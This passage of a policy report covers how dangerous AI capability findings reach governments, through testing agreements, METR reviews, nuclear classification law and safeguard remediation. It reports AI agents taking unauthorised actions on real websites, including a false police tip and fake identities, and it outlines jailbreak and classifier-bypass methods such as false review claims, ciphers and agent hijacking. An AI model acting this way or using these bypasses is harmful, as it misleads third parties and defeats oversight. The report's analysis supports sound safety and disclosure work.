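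In the earlier example, a developer's unreleased model can coach a novice through a virologist's laboratory work. Nobody has been hurt and no one has stolen anything, so the incident rules in the EU, California and New York don't apply. Officials might still learn of the finding through two weaker duties. If the developer has signed the EU code and releases the model in Europe, it must give the AI Office a report on the model's risks, and update the report if its reasons for calling those risks acceptable no longer hold. In California, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

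Those duties could produce a useful but late warning. A developer that spends four months deciding whether to release the model can wait until the end of that period to tell the AI Office, and never has to tell it if the release is abandoned. Open-weight models take about the same time to match a leading hacking capability.

Tying reports to incidents is practical because an incident has a date, so a regulator can tell whether a company missed the deadline. A capability develops gradually, and two competent testers can disagree about when it became dangerous. The 2024 plan warns that if the threshold is vague, companies might flood the coordinator with reports to avoid blame, or report nothing. It suggests an agreed scale with stated thresholds. A law could then start the reporting period when a developer's own test result crosses one of them.

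### A false tip in Philadelphia

A small case in 2026 shows how late a notice can be when nobody has decided in advance who should receive it. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other actions its models had taken on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

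The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Their objection was reasonable even though the harm was slight, because a detective who believed the tip could have spent those two months following it up. Although Anthropic could investigate its model, only the police could check whether the tip had affected a case.

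This was an incident involving a model's behaviour, not a discovery about what the model could do, but it still fits none of the triggers in the table, since nobody was injured and no catastrophe became more likely. A tighter deadline might not have helped much. A duty to report also needs a duty to monitor models, because California's 15 days start when a developer discovers an incident. A developer that doesn't check what its models are doing can take months to discover one and still report on time.

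### Developer first or government first

Software researchers report flaws to the maker first because the maker can repair the product. For an AI model, the best argument for keeping that order is speed. Suppose an evaluator finds on a Friday evening that a public model will guide a beginner through making a toxin. By Saturday the developer can tighten its filters, suspend accounts and search its records for other people who asked the same thing, none of which a government agency can do. The developer can also test the model without its safeguards to find out whether the instructions are correct or only sound convincing, which spares officials some false alarms.

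A government may also overreact. A bypass that Amazon reported led to the June restrictions on Fable 5, though Anthropic regarded the bypass as narrow. Hersman describes the episode as a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went, and thinks it left little trust between them. A researcher who wants a filter repaired may hesitate to set off another such episode.

The case for telling the government first is that the developer has a conflict of interest and can do only so much about the finding. A finding can delay a lucrative launch, and developers have already disputed or ignored reports from outside testers. Even an honest developer can't remove the capability, doesn't know which rivals' models share it and has no authority over hospitals or DNA suppliers. When companies decided among themselves who needed to know about the processor flaws found in 2017, they left out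 the government's computer emergency team.

However, governments have interests of their own. The NSA, which decides which models cross the cyber threshold, also breaks into foreign computer systems and keeps some of the flaws it knows about secret to use in those operations. Such an agency might prefer to use a new capability quietly instead of warning people about it. To address this problem, the 2024 plan suggested that the United States credibly signal to other countries that it would not turn a reported capability into a weapon. Sending the report to a civilian body such as CAISI as well as to a security agency would offer modest protection, because a second office would then know about the finding.

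The order of notification should depend on the finding. A finder who has a single bypass should tell the developer first, since the developer can fix it and nobody else needs to act in the meantime. The head start should be short. Seventy-two hours would be reasonable, and it has precedents in New York's new law and in a 2022 federal law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. If the developer hasn't acted by then and the bypass lets people get help with weapons, the finder should tell the government.

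If the finding concerns the capability itself, the finder should tell the developer and the government on the same day. The 2024 plan also sends such reports to both, but it doesn't specify how soon one should follow the other. The developer can restrict access while the government starts the slower work of warning defenders. The developer needs the full transcripts to reproduce the result, but the government can begin with only the model's name, what it can do, how often it succeeds and how much skill the user needs.

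Often the developer makes the finding itself, and its only choice is when to tell the government. It should report as soon as its testers have repeated the result, whether or not it intends to release the model, because DNA suppliers and hospital administrators can't start preparing until somebody tells them. Waiting until the release would suit the company best, since its safeguards would be ready and it could present them along with the danger, but it would delay those preparations.

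## What pre-deployment testing agreements do with dangerous findings

A developer may prefer to wait until release to tell the government about a dangerous capability, but government testers sometimes find it first. Several large developers let CAISI or UK AISI test their unreleased models under voluntary agreements. In the example of the model that can coach a novice through a virologist's laboratory work, government testers might discover this ability a month before the planned release.

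1. Access: the developer gives the testers the new model, often along with a version whose safeguards it has reduced or removed.
2. Testing: the testers measure the model's skill at virology on the unprotected version, then try to get the same help past the safeguards.
3. Report: they send the developer their results and the prompts that worked.
4. Response: the developer strengthens its filters and the testers attack them again. The filters now stop most of the prompts, but the unprotected model is as good a coach as before.
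5. Release decision: the developer decides whether to go ahead.
6. Publication: the developer may describe the tests when it releases the model, and the testers may publish their own account if the agreement lets them.

This works like ordinary coordinated disclosure. It suits a safeguard bypass well but does much less about the model's skill at virology. Somebody still has to warn the DNA suppliers, and whether the testers may do so depends on terms that are mostly secret.

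### CAISI's agreements

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The agreements were memorandums of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

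Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST gave no breakdown of the evaluations, so outsiders can't tell how many produced alarming findings.

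The text of the agreements is secret, so the public doesn't know how long CAISI has to keep a finding confidential or whether it may publish one over a developer's objection. CAISI has more freedom with open-weight models. It could download GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai, and it published detailed scores for the model.

More is known about how the government shares findings internally. Evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow for testing in classified settings, which questions about nuclear weapons require. An official who understands viruses could therefore learn of a virology finding within days. When a danger has no fix, this is probably the most useful thing the agreements do.

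Sharing with allies is less certain. In 2024 the American institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart when giving developers feedback, and the two worked together in 2025. The May 2026 announcement mentions only American agencies.

NIST has announced no power to delay a release, and it describes the product improvements that follow from testing as voluntary.

### The 30-day window

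Executive Order 14409 opened a second route in June 2026 for models that the NSA places above its classified threshold for hacking skill. The order calls such a model a "covered frontier model". The model's developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", according to the order's text in the Federal Register.

The 30 days therefore end when selected companies get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the developer then spent two months working with those companies before releasing the model publicly, the government would have had up to three months' notice of the public release. But "up to 30 days" also permits notice of only three days before the companies get the model. If a developer uses a powerful model only internally, there is no release date from which to count back the 30 days.

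President Trump had pulled an earlier draft of the executive order on 21 May, reportedly because he worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. Thirty days is long enough to run a benchmark, but it is probably too short to repair serious weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and far too short for hospitals or utilities to prepare for what the model can do.

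The order promises developers confidentiality, protection for their intellectual property and limits on disclosure, but leaves the details to a framework that agencies had to design by 1 August, by Morrison Foerster's calculation in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported growing concern that the administration had declined to publish the framework. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that a classified threshold also lets the government widen or narrow its reviews without public notice.

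Agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order has no provision for publishing results. Arnold & Porter listed as an open question how far the law would protect what developers hand over from freedom of information requests, which anyone can make for federal records. A developer that fears disclosure through such a request has a reason to hand over less.

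Since the order rules out mandatory licensing, an official who finds something alarming on day 20 can ask the developer to wait but can't use the order to require it. Developers may still feel pressure to agree. Arnold & Porter note that the order doesn't specify what happens to developers who decline to take part, and Davis Wright Tremaine raise the possibility that the government will use its early access to extract concessions. When officials acted against a model that same month, Claude Fable 5, they used export controls.

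### The UK AI Security Institute

British testing is also voluntary. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the institute aims to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers secure their systems. The document describes deep access to non-public tools and safeguard details but gives no terms for confidentiality or publication.

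The institute has published findings that embarrassed developers. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They reviewed 122 runs of one cyber challenge and found that in ten of them an AI agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. On 4 August the institute published a report that named the models. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) lists 17 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute accepted some of the blame because it had enabled internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards.

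A week from discovery to publication is very fast, but the institute's own test had affected outsiders, so it had reasons to disclose that wouldn't apply to an ordinary finding about what a model can do.

About five weeks later, news broke that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The Cabinet Office responded that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with industry partners, including Anthropic (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that both companies would keep new models from the institute.

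Ticong explains that in such a case the institute can still find problems after a release, but it has missed the period when the developer could most easily change the safeguards. The break seems to have been short, since in December the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which includes results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

| Arrangement | Confidentiality | Publication by the testers | Sharing | Power to delay release |
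|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Text secret | Terms secret | Other US agencies, through TRAINS; worked with UK AISI in 2025 | None announced |
| 30-day window | Nondisclosure promised, terms secret | No provision in the order | Several US agencies; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | None |
| UK AISI | Testing terms not public | Terms not public, but it has published critical findings | Worked with CAISI in 2025 | None |

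### What government testers found in 2025

The best evidence that testing agreements lead to fixes dates from 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described what the two institutes had found in their systems.

In July, CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI had studied the product before its release, but it found these flaws by attacking the version already on sale. Its experts first thought that OpenAI's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user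 had logged in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

UK AISI worked with OpenAI from May to August on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its filters, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also exempted their accounts from bans. The two teams met roughly once a week, and UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI changed its product's settings, corrected its policy enforcement and retrained some classifiers. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have caught and banned an ordinary user.

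Both institutes also attacked the classifiers that protect Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes what they found before and after release. They bypassed the classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, disguising requests with ciphers, or breaking harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic patched the false-review bypass. It rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards to address a universal jailbreak that encoded whole conversations, because a patch would have stopped only that one version. An automated system produced another universal jailbreak by repeatedly improving a weaker attack, and Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to strengthen its defences when it published the findings.

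These good results owe much to the testers' access. Anthropic let them see the scores its classifiers assigned to each attempt, so they could tell whether an attack was getting closer to working, while an outsider would learn only that the model refused.

Every case, however, was a safeguard bypass or a software flaw, so the developer had something to repair. Anthropic mentions that the testers used unprotected models to benchmark capabilities, but gives none of the results. The published details also came from the developers themselves. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed CAISI's part in the work and referred readers to the companies' posts for the details, as did UK AISI. Developers normally wait for a repair before publishing, so a finding nobody could repair is the kind least likely to appear in such a post.

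### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Private evaluators work under contracts that the developer writes or negotiates, and some of the contract terms are public. METR is an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

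On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to do much damage, so the judgement will expire as the models improve. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

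The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers this, but readers had to take its word for how much weaker the monitoring was.

A second review, on 5 November, covered how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public and private versions of the report again differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's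 central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement was accurate but less informative than "about 2" would have been.

Anthropic had less control over publication in the November review than in the October one. For the October review, it could veto publication or redact any part, but it did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say its comments led to small changes in wording and method but did not change their conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic could redact only information that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any of its findings depended heavily on it.

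METR had used a similar arrangement in the spring for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could approve which of its non-public evidence appeared, but none had editorial control, according to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

The right to a statement about redactions is modest but valuable. If a company removes a paragraph about a weapon, readers still learn that something important is missing, and an official with the necessary clearance knows what to ask for.

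### Whether dependence keeps testers quiet

An evaluator who publishes something damaging may not get access to the next model. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't check Anthropic because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also cites METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees have desks. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors.

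METR relies on donations rather than fees from the companies it assesses, though it acknowledges that they have given it access to their models and tokens to use them for free. It still depends on the companies for that access, which is the kind of dependence that matters most here.

The argument for confidentiality is that evaluators wouldn't get access without it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive and some would help malicious actors. Anthropic has therefore begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and METR will publish its results. Without some promise of secrecy, METR would never have seen the examples that made it doubt Anthropic's monitoring, and the public wouldn't have heard about them. CAISI and UK AISI would probably have had to test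 the same protected products as everyone else.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that even a perfectly honest evaluator asks the public to accept a private judgement. Cotra doubts that anyone can build safety standards on judgements that others can't examine. This seems right for the risk of losing control of AI, which experts haven't agreed how to measure. It applies less to a recipe for a toxin, where the evidence is clearer and publishing it would itself cause harm.

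The record so far doesn't support the simplest version of the objection. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its view that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than before. But UK AISI lost early access to an Anthropic model within weeks of publishing an unflattering report. The timing is only weak evidence that the report was the reason, because Anthropic was then limiting Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations. Ticong notes, however, that the institute had been able to test Mythos 5 under a similar restriction.

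Neither case is a hard test. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so its criticism didn't require the company to hold back a product. Nobody yet knows what an evaluator that depends on the developer for access would do with a finding that ought to delay a major release, or how the developer would respond. There would also be no evidence if an evaluator softened a sentence to keep its access.

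Better contracts could reduce the problem. A developer could grant access for a fixed term, such as two years, so that it couldn't end the arrangement after one bad review. For a capability with no fix, the right to publish matters less than the right to tell a government, because a responsible evaluator wouldn't publish the details anyway. Every testing contract should name an agency that the evaluator may contact without the developer's consent, on the same day it reports to the developer.

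## Nuclear-relevant outputs and specialist agencies

An evaluator who finds that a model gives useful help with nuclear weapons needs to reach an agency whose staff hold security clearances, because the facts needed to check the model's answer are classified. In the United States, the answer may be classified too, even though a private company's model wrote it.

### Information that is secret from the start

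US officials usually classify information only after deciding that it needs protection, but information about nuclear weapons is secret until they decide to release it. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces this to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, where all atomic energy information was "born classified".

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 applies the same principle to Restricted Data. The term covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that the data need not come from the government or government research. A hobbyist who worked out part of a weapon design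 at home could therefore create Restricted Data.

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) sets out the detailed rules, which apply to anyone who generates information that might be Restricted Data. The department presumes that new information meeting the definition of Restricted Data is classified until the director of its Office of Classification decides. The director considers, among other things, whether the information would help terrorists or another country build a weapon and whether experts already know it. The director can't classify information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

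Only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can classify information that private people generated without a government contract, and they must do it in writing. An evaluator could therefore argue that a model's output isn't Restricted Data until one of them signs, but anyone who has material that might contain Restricted Data must still protect it and have the Department of Energy review it before publishing it.

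### What an evaluator can do with the evidence

Suppose a nonprofit tests a chatbot's knowledge of nuclear weapons and gets back a page of design details. The evaluator, a physicist who has never held a security clearance, can't tell whether the page is accurate, copied from a public website or invented. There is nothing to report if it is worthless, but if it is accurate and new, the evaluator has a possible nuclear secret on an ordinary laptop. The Department of Energy requires people to protect such material at the highest level of secrecy it might turn out to need. The developer probably has a copy in its records as well.

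Emailing the output to the developer is the obvious next step but also the riskiest, because American law punishes people who pass on Restricted Data, even if they obtained it lawfully. According to PolicyRisk's *Communication of Restricted Data*, the maximum penalty is life imprisonment for someone who intends to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, and ten years for someone who has reason to believe the data will be used that way. An evaluator who reports a problem in good faith would probably fall into neither group.

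A separate offence, set out in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2277*, is more worrying for AI companies. It applies to current and former federal employees, contractors and contractors' staff who knowingly give Restricted Data to someone not authorised to receive it, even if they intend no harm. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all won Pentagon contracts in 2025, so this offence may well cover their employees.

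Counsel Stack's *Receipt of Restricted Data* says that acquiring Restricted Data is an offence only if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Under this law, an honest tester faces more risk from forwarding the answer than from seeing it, despite the 2024 plan's warning about testers who receive such secrets.

Publishing the page would not get the evaluator a clear answer about it either. The current eCFR text of *Management of Restricted Data* prohibits people with access to Restricted Data, the experts who could settle the question, from confirming whether something in the open literature is classified or accurate. A leak doesn't automatically declassify information.

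The safest course is to stop the test, leave the output where it is and call the Department of Energy. The evaluator can name the model and the general subject without repeating the output, and the department can then say how to handle it. It is better to agree on a telephone number with the department before the test starts.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The main legal precedent is the US government's 1979 suit against the magazine *The Progressive* over an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. On 27 February the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to verify the technical details. Two days later the department called to say that the article contained Restricted Data. It offered to help rewrite the secret parts, and the government sued after the magazine refused.

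In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication of the disputed parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb on 26 March. He accepted that nobody could build such a bomb in a basement, but thought the article could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that a mistaken ban would seriously damage press freedom, but that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war, which would be irreversible.

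The defendants argued that Morland's information was already public. The government replied that it could classify even public facts if someone combined them into something dangerous. Warren found ideas in the article that he couldn't find in public sources, so he didn't rest his decision on the government's claim. But he gave weight to the skill it had taken to ask the right questions and to tell useful facts from useless ones. Language models are good at combining scattered facts. If the government's argument is right, a model could produce classified information from unclassified documents.

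Warren refused to lift the ban in his second *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* ruling that June. By then the defendants had shown that the government had accidentally left two secret reports on the public shelves of the Los Alamos library. Warren held that the mistake didn't put the reports in the public domain, and said he couldn't tell whether a foreign government had read them.

The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts that the government gave up on the ban because other publications had printed the information, and that *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional, so the case is a weak precedent for either side.

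How the case began may matter more to an evaluator than the ruling. The magazine asked whether its article was accurate, and the government effectively confirmed publicly that it was by trying to suppress it. Someone who sends the department an alarming output can expect a fast response if the output is accurate, but the department probably won't explain why.

### How the NNSA passed on a test without the secrets

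The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for American nuclear weapons, avoided much of this problem by testing a model itself. In April 2024, its experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, which meant trying to get dangerous answers out of it. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. The pilot was due to continue until February 2025 with a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers could ask about real secrets and judge the answers because everything stayed on government-approved computers.

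The US Department of Energy (DOE) and Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear conversations so that the DOE could tell Anthropic what to guard against. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the work on 21 August, and Anthropic describes how the classifier was built.

1. After about a year of red-teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate weapons development from harmless talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that Anthropic's staff could see.
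2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial test prompts, some dangerous and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. The NNSA checked whether the results matched the right labels. Anthropic made corrections and they repeated the process.

Because the prompts were artificial, the NNSA never had to see users' conversations and Anthropic never had to see classified facts. The NNSA kept its capability finding secret and gave Anthropic only a list for recognising dangerous conversations, which Anthropic could act on without learning how much help Claude had given the agency's testers.

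In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. The three rates imply that nearly three quarters of them were dangerous. If there were 300 prompts, the classifier missed about 11 of 220 dangerous ones, and only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 80.

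Small error rates matter because very few people who ask a chatbot about nuclear topics want to build a weapon. If ten of 100,000 such conversations were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers would face about 1,000 false alarms alongside nine or ten real ones.

Anthropic got false alarms once it began running the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This was a fair test of the classifier outside the laboratory, though the red-teamers' prompts were deliberately alarming and a real weapons programme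 would presumably be more careful.

### The partnership in 2026

The NNSA's work with Anthropic depended on good relations between the company and the government, which broke down within months. By 6 March 2026 President Trump had told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, pointed to the classifier as part of the company's work with the agency.

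Anthropic can run the classifier without the NNSA, but it needs someone with a security clearance to judge whether the warning signs still suit newer models. The dispute didn't end all government testing of Anthropic's models, since American testers attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June. But a safeguard that takes classified knowledge to maintain shouldn't depend on one company's standing with the government.

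Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI had already tested its o1 model another way, by recruiting nine specialists to question a version without safety training, using unclassified but potentially sensitive information. Avoiding classified information makes the results easier to handle, but probably leaves out the most important questions. OpenAI could now go further. It has researchers with security clearances, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, and Los Alamos has run OpenAI's models on a classified network since 2025.

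### Chemical and biological findings

In 1979 the Federation of American Scientists, which advised Warren's court, warned that genetic engineering might one day produce a similar case, involving a means of destruction that nobody ought to publish but that the public badly needed to discuss. Congress has not passed an equivalent of the Restricted Data rules for biology or chemistry. The government could still try to stop someone from publishing a recipe for a pathogen, since Warren thought the danger would have justified his ban even without the Atomic Energy Act. But it would have to persuade a judge without a law that already defined the recipe as secret.

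An evaluator can therefore keep a worrying answer about a virus, show it to a virologist and send it to the developer, subject to export controls and ordinary caution. Developers also publish much more about these hazards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the company treats all three models in the family as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 credits the Center for AI Safety, an outside group, with contributing to one of the tests in this field.

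Finding the right official is the harder problem. The routes in this table are based on the work each body already does, and no law sets them.

| Hazard | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | NNSA | Ministry of Defence and the Atomic Weapons Establishment |
| Chemical weapons | CAISI, then the Pentagon | UK AISI, then the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory |
| Biological weapons | CAISI, then the Department of Health and Human Services and the Pentagon | UK AISI, then the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the UK Health Security Agency |
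| Cyberattacks | CAISI, the NSA and CISA | UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre |

An AI institute is a sensible first contact for chemical and biological findings because it can repeat the test and knows which specialists to call. A nuclear finding should go straight to the specialists, since every extra office that handles the evidence needs cleared staff and computers. A finder who isn't sure whether an answer is about weapons or ordinary nuclear physics should treat it as weapons-related until the NNSA says otherwise.

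The British route may have become slower. In September 2026, the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). If American reviewers found a biological danger first, Britain's health agency would depend on them to share the finding.

### What secrecy costs

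Secrecy keeps weapons information from people who might use it, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the judgement of the government and the company. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had disclosed no findings from the NNSA pilot. The public knows how well the classifier sorted artificial prompts, but not whether Claude could have helped anyone build a weapon without the classifier.

Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, an extract from a WIRED article, gives two reasons to doubt that a chatbot could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The basic science is 80 years old, and North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot's help. The classifier's published error rates don't show whether the danger it guards against is serious or very small. In biology, a sceptical virologist could write harder questions, test the model and publish the scores, but a sceptical physicist who wrote realistic nuclear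 questions might create Restricted Data in the process.

The department's rules forbid officials from classifying information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. Anyone may ask the department to declassify something, but they must first describe it, which is difficult for someone who has never seen it. People with access, who mostly work for the government or its contractors, can challenge a classification decision internally.

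Some of this secrecy is avoidable. The NNSA could publish how many models it has tested, whether any gave meaningful help beyond public sources, and when it last checked the classifier, without describing a weapon. It could also have cleared scientists from a laboratory that didn't help build the classifier repeat the tests and publish whether they agreed.

According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the government has extended secrecy beyond nuclear weapons to the NSA's hacking benchmark and the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. Nuclear designs have to stay secret, but describing how officials test models doesn't reveal them.

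## What counts as a fix when the capability stays in the model

The classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA identifies dangerous conversations but doesn't remove nuclear knowledge from Claude. Most remediation for AI models works this way. The developer, and sometimes a government, treats a finding as resolved even though the model still has the capability.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers' safety policies set capability thresholds. When a model crosses one and could enable serious harm without further protection, the developer adds safeguards but doesn't have to remove the capability. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) called the state of such safeguards "nascent".

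### Training the model to refuse

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by giving it examples and rewarding refusals. This changes what the model tends to say but leaves most of its knowledge intact, so a request that doesn't resemble the training examples may still get an answer.

Testers measure refusals by sending the model harmful requests, many of them disguised. A model that refused everything would pass such a test, so *FORTRESS* (2025) paired each of its 500 expert-written prompts with a harmless version. The models it tested are now old, but their scores show how differently developers balanced refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 out of 100 for risk and 22 for refusing harmless requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66 and 1.4.

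Refusals can also fail almost completely. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested. DeepSeek had released the model with a publicly known flaw, because a public jailbreak for its previous model still worked without changes. Better-defended models also weaken under attack. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, tested 39 models, and none was as safe under attack as in normal use.

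### Classifiers and the work they block

A classifier sits outside the model, so a developer can replace it without retraining the model. Anthropic did this in June 2026, within about two weeks of learning of a bypass. Deciding what to block is difficult, particularly in computer security, where attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts requests to Claude Fable 5 into four groups.

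| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
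| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. A request for help with it can look exactly like a criminal's request, because the two may differ only in who is asking and whether the owner agreed. The classifier can't check either, so a hospital's security team can't rely on Fable 5 to show that a flaw in its network is exploitable.

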